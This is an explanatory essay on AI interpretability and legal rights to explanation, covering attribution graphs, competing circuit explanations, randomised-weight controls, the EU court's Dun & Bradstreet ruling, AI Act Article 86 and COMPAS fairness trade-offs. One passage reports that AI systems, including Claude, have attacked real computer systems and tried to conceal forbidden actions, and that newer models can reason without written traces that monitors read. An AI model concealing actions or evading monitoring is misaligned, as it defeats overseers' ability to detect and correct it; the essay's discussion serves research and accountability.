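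Other groups have repeated parts of this on models with public weights. Arora and colleagues found a very similar route in a version of Llama. *ADAG* (2026) used questions about state capitals to test software that automatically labels and groups the parts of a graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) traced the Dallas prompt in Google's small Gemma-2-2B with publicly available tools.

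Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method takes the model's attention as given, so a graph can't show why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another. Whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The labels are also simplified, and one of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, which played little part in the answer about Austin.

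An attribution graph gives a partial account of one answer, which falls far short of Yosinski's standard of understanding every weight. It can be useful when the question is about that answer, but it provides little assurance about the model as a whole. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their methods found no sign of danger in a model, this would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

### Is there only one explanation?

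Researchers have since tested Rudin's objection directly on networks small enough to check every possibility. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute simple logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate XOR, which always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

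The researchers took a network with two hidden layers of three units each and tested its possible sub-networks, or circuits. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each could be read as a consistent set of logical steps in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where the intermediate steps might be. They accepted only those where changing the step had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted, and found a total of 159 valid placements across the two algorithms, with some for each.

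When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. The researchers also could not single out one explanation by choosing the simplest.

This is strong support for Rudin. It also affects the Dallas example, because the 159 placements passed the same general kind of test as the swap between Texas and California. The swap shows that the model holds something that works like "the state in question" and uses it to choose a capital, but not that the graph's features and links are the only correct description of how it does this. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but think someone would have to show why the problem should disappear with size. In a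 bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

Whether this matters depends on how the competing explanations differ. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions, and physicists accept both. Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who wants an explanation in order to predict or control a network could take the same attitude. But two explanations that give the same predictions for every tested input may give different predictions for a new one, and then an engineer's choice between them matters a great deal.

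Rudin also suspected that people would choose the explanation they wanted, but in at least one case they did not. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes rhyming couplets, they expected it to improvise and pick a rhyme at the end of the line. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planning of this kind in about half of the poems they examined. They hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance, so this is weaker than a formal test, but the method can evidently produce results its users didn't expect.

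### The dead salmon

Bornstein compared these doubts with a worry he took from Martha Farah, that brain images show researchers their own inventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops the same comparison. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The spots appeared because a scan involves thousands of separate tests. With the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests of pure noise will produce about 500 positive results unless the researcher corrects for the number of tests.

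The artificial equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the researchers randomised the weights of BERT, an older language model, and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal activity still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on this activity could predict the answer to some extent. Presumably the random weights scrambled the words without erasing them, so the classifier did the learning itself. The paper also cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random networks.

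The obvious remedy is to run every analysis on both the trained network and a randomised copy, and to count only the difference as a discovery. When the researchers did this for classifiers like those they had trained on BERT, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially. This check gives AI researchers an advantage over neuroscientists, who cannot randomise the connections in a person's brain and scan it again. Bornstein thought the obstacles shared by the two fields might be inherent in studying intelligence, but at least one of them is much easier to deal with in a machine.

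A randomised copy doesn't help with every problem. A trained network often has several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour, so researchers may remove one, see no change because another takes over, and wrongly conclude that the first did nothing. An intervention can also activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, which can mislead researchers into thinking it matters. The paper recommends more targeted interventions and a statement of how uncertain each explanation is. It also treats explanations as models that are good or bad for a particular purpose, instead of seeking one true explanation. This is close to Bornstein's conclusion that explanations may depend on their context.

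### What researchers are aiming for now

In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Behind the Curtain* that the people who build AI still admit they don't fully understand it, as Bornstein had written ten years earlier. Researchers disagree about how fully they should try to understand it.

Some of the largest groups have adopted more modest goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now chooses problems that bear directly on making AI safe and judges its methods by whether they help. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey, the first author of the Dallas study, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by taking them apart, but it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or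 within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

Lindsey's reasons concern urgency more than the philosophical problem of competing explanations. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but newer models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to a particular incident, and a partial tool may be enough to find out.

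The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is a tool of this kind. It reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation by estimating how small changes in the activity there affect what comes later. The original version averages these estimates, some of them very noisy, over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that October. It sorts the activity into clusters and mostly discards the ones that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

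Others remain more ambitious. In *on optimism for interpretability*, the start-up Goodfire says it is confident because researchers have already found circuits and orderly structures inside models. Goodfire's optimism is unsurprising, since its business depends on interpretability, but it isn't alone. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI held talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Barez and colleagues count six research programmes in all, and they list as an open problem the question of when anyone needs to understand a model's mechanism at all.

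OpenAI has also tried to make networks easier to read from the start. In its weight-sparse transformers, training forces most of the weights to be zero, so each unit connects to only a few others and the circuits are small enough to follow. This is closer to Rudin's approach than to Yosinski's, though the result is still a neural network and not a set of readable terms like the pneumonia model. OpenAI's researchers found that for a model of a given size, sparser weights make the circuits easier to read but the model less capable. They thus measured the kind of trade-off that DARPA's chart had only sketched. They also found that making models larger reduces this trade-off, although they had not yet managed to keep very large ones readable.

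## Does accountability require an explanation, and what does the law demand?

Malioutov's insurance client chose a model with readable rules over a more accurate neural network because its staff "could relate to [it] more", as Malioutov told Bornstein. No law required this choice. It is sensible for a company that relies on a tool every day to want this, but a customer it turns down wants to know whether the decision was mistaken or unlawful, and how to challenge it. Demands for accountability are mostly about people in this position.

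Bornstein cited the European Union as evidence that governments were worried too, writing in Nautilus that it had "recently proposed" a right to explanation without specifying what "transparency" means. The European Parliament had already adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, four months before the essay appeared, and it was due to apply from May 2018. Bornstein was right that the legislators had left important terms undefined, but legal scholars also disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation at all.

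### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has consented. In those two cases, the company must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, state a point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 require the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble.

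In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the law would "effectively create" a right to explanation. Their paper was part of the same workshop as Lipton's and soon shaped press coverage, including the Wired article that Bornstein cites. They relied on the law's phrase about meaningful information, and argued that an adequate explanation would at least describe how a model's inputs relate to its predictions. An applicant could then find out whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to members of a minority. They were pessimistic about explaining the weights in a neural network.

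Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). In 2013 the European Parliament had wanted to put a right to explanation in the binding article, but the Council suggested moving it to a recital, and the final text put it there. Wachter and colleagues concluded from this drafting history that legislators had deliberately left the right out of Article 22.

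They also did not think the other articles filled the gap. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to inform people around the time they collect the data, before there is any decision to explain. At that stage, a lender can say that it scores applicants by income and payment history, but not why it will reject a particular person. Article 15 lets people ask for information later, but Wachter and colleagues thought it covered only the general workings of the system. They called this a "right to be informed". *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) also expressed doubt, and warned that countries might interpret the provisions differently.

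Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), thought both earlier papers had neglected the most relevant words in the law. On their reading, the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is presumably not an engineer, and good enough for that person to exercise their rights. Someone who suspects discrimination, for example, must learn enough to judge whether they have a case. Selbst and Powles did not want the law to prescribe one form of explanation. Requiring the main factors behind every decision might exclude neural networks that a company could usefully explain in another way.

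### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. CK's credit score was actually good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

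CK asked how the check worked. Dun & Bradstreet answered that it had used certain socio-demographic data and weighted them equally, according to extracts from the judgment on the legal site datenrecht.ch. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this answer was not enough for CK to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The court that later had to enforce this finding asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet must do in practice.

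The Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 includes a right to an explanation. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because people could not be expected to follow either. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

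Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. A company that makes this argument now has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot decide this in advance, as an Austrian provision had done by generally denying access that would endanger a trade secret. So a regulator may learn exactly how a company weights each item while the person gets only a summary.

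The ruling is closest to the position of Selbst and Powles. The Court relied on the provision they had emphasised, and judged an explanation by whether it lets someone contest a decision under Article 22. Goodman and Flaxman were correct that the right exists, though they had said little about its legal basis. The Court also supplied some of the definition of "transparency" that Bornstein had found missing, but only for one purpose, which is much easier than defining it for every purpose.

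### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence passed in 2024, is titled "Right to explanation of individual decision-making". According to the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They make this request to the deployer, meaning the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it.

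The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The law firm Cobalt gives recruitment, creditworthiness, education, law enforcement and border control as examples of Annex III uses. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national laws can make exceptions.

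Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply to decisions that are only partly automated. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after seriously considering an AI system's ranking, Article 22 may not apply, but Article 86 could. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it would probably add little for someone in CK's position. For this reason, AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, has argued that Article 86 may have limited practical effect.

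It is unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86. The article falls under the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU passed an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk, and most of the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change the text of Article 86. The right therefore formally applies already, but it depends on a category whose rules do not apply yet, and a deployer could well argue that nobody can use it before December 2027.

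The same amendment says that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two specific provisions.

### Does anyone have to look inside the network?

Neither law requires anyone to read a network's weights or trace its features. Both concern a decision, which a company can often explain by describing the data and procedure and by testing the model from outside. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant who earns €1,800 a month and has made two late payments. If the model accepts the application when the lender changes only the income to €2,100, the lender can tell the applicant that an extra €300 a month would have been enough. This test works the same way for a neural network as for a short list of rules.

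Wachter and Mittelstadt had helped develop this approach. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) argues that explanations can serve people's aims without describing a system's internal logic. Counterfactual explanations also partly avoid the problem that many accounts may fit the same network, because a regulator can check them by running the model again, whichever account of its internal steps is correct.

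However, many statements of this kind can be true at once, and the company chooses which to report. If moving to another postcode would also have changed the result, a lender might prefer to talk about income. A version of Rudin's worry that people pick the explanation they want therefore applies here too. A true statement can also describe a bad rule. In the pneumonia study, changing the asthma entry would have shown any doctor the model's mistake, but only if someone had thought to try it.

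The Court's words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible story that has nothing to do with how a company's model behaves. The model's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. Selbst and Powles accepted that companies may be unable to use a technology that cannot meet the law's demands. For a credit model with a few dozen named inputs, testing from outside will probably be enough. It is harder to say what would be enough for a language model that reads an applicant's whole letter, since someone could edit the letter in countless ways. Attribution graphs might help an investigator there, but they are still too incomplete to be the routine answer to a rejected applicant.

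### Checking COMPAS from the outside

Even if every rejected applicant receives an accurate explanation, those individual explanations may also fail to reveal that the system makes more mistakes about one group than another. Bornstein discussed this problem in his second essay for Nautilus, *Are Algorithms Building the New Infrastructure of Racism?* (2017).

His main example is COMPAS, software that many American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. It used the answers to 137 questions, and judges consulted its scores when deciding on bail. The questionnaire did not ask about race, but it included questions whose answers correlate with race, such as whether the defendant's neighbourhood had much crime and whether they had trouble finding work above the minimum wage. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, said it had made its predictions equally accurate for people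 of every skin colour.

In 2015, journalists at ProPublica tested this with public records from Broward County, Florida, by comparing defendants' COMPAS scores with their later arrests. When COMPAS rated people as high-risk, its predictions came true about equally often for black and white defendants, but it tended to overestimate the risk for black defendants and underestimate it for white ones. The journalists found this without access to the formula, using only each defendant's score, later arrests and race.

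An audit of this kind cannot show why a particular defendant's score was high, or which of the 137 questions caused the disparity. Faults in the records also affect the audit. COMPAS predicted new arrests, and if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same behaviour, that difference affects both the predictions and the data that journalists use to check them.

European regulators also recommend audits. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) cites official guidelines on the GDPR that call for testing algorithms to show that they do not produce discriminatory or erroneous results. An auditor who wants to compare racial groups needs to know each person's race, but the law restricts the use of such data. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act eases this restriction by letting more companies and deployers process sensitive data when that is strictly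 necessary to detect or correct bias. In many cases, though, it does not require them to check for bias.

Repairing a bias may still involve a model's internals. Google Translate used to turn a gender-neutral Turkish pronoun into "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse, which any user could see. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues worked on the underlying problem in word embeddings, models that represent words as points in space. In Bornstein's simplified picture, "man" and "woman" are the lower corners of a square, with "doctor" above "man" and "nurse" above "woman". The repair moves both professions to the middle of the top edge, so each is equally far from "man" and "woman". Crowdworkers decided which associations counted as biased, so even this repair depended on people's opinions about fairness.

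### Two kinds of fairness

Northpointe answered ProPublica that more black defendants were later re-arrested, so their higher scores as a group were no surprise. Bornstein calls this an essentialist fallacy, because it treats a pattern in some past police records as a fact about other people in other places. His objection to the data is fair, but it does not resolve the statistical disagreement, because Northpointe and ProPublica were measuring different things and a score usually cannot satisfy both measures.

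An invented example shows the conflict. Take two groups of 100 people, A and B, in which 50 and 20 people respectively will reoffend. A program flags some people in each group as high-risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 (60% of 50) | 12 (60% of 20) |
| Others flagged by mistake | 10 | 4 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 30 of 40 (75%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
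| False alarm rate among people who do not reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The program is fair by Northpointe's standard, because flagged people in either group have a 75% chance of reoffending. It also flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups. But people in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as non-reoffenders in group B, which is the kind of disparity ProPublica objected to.

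This follows from the numbers alone. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, s the share of reoffenders the program flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend, then

false alarm rate = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

When s and v are the same for both groups, only p can make a difference, and a larger p means more false alarms. The conflict disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program never flags anyone wrongly. (Bornstein describes Northpointe's standard as equal overall accuracy, which is slightly off. In this example the program is right about 70 people in group A and 88 in group B.)

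The designers could make the false alarm rates equal, but they would have to give up something else. If they raised the rate in group B to 20% and still caught 12 reoffenders, they would flag 28 people, and only 43% of them would reoffend. If they lowered the rate in group A to 5% and kept the share of flagged people who reoffend at 75%, they would flag about 10 people and miss more than 40 of the 50 reoffenders. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that COMPAS could make errors at equal rates if its designers accepted slightly lower accuracy for black defendants. She told Bornstein that this "may be a tradeoff you want to make."

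Explaining the model doesn't remove this choice, because the formula doesn't depend on how the model works. The result would be the same for a neural network, a list of three rules or a judge who relied on experience. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, whose group proved the incompatibility, told Bornstein that it affects any system that assigns risk scores, including one made up of human decision-makers. A readable model might help people find a badly chosen question or improve the predictions, which would make the conflict smaller. But someone would still have to decide which mistakes matter more, and that person can be held accountable for the decision even if nobody has read the model's weights.

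Bornstein worried that such decisions are hard to reverse. He compared them to the work of the planner Robert Moses, who, by Bornstein's account, built overpasses on Long Island too low for public buses in order to keep poor people, and especially people of colour, away from the beaches. Lawmakers later changed the rules about buses, but the bridges stayed. "It's very hard to tear down a bridge once it's up," Moses said. Bornstein's examples from computing were air traffic control systems that ran on software from the 1970s and hospitals that still used an old version of Windows when the WannaCry worm struck in 2017.

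A risk score should be easier to replace than an operating system, but a court that buys a new score may well keep the same arrest records and the same idea of fairness. The law can also protect old systems. Under the amended AI Act, the rules generally apply to a high-risk system in use before the new deadlines only if its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
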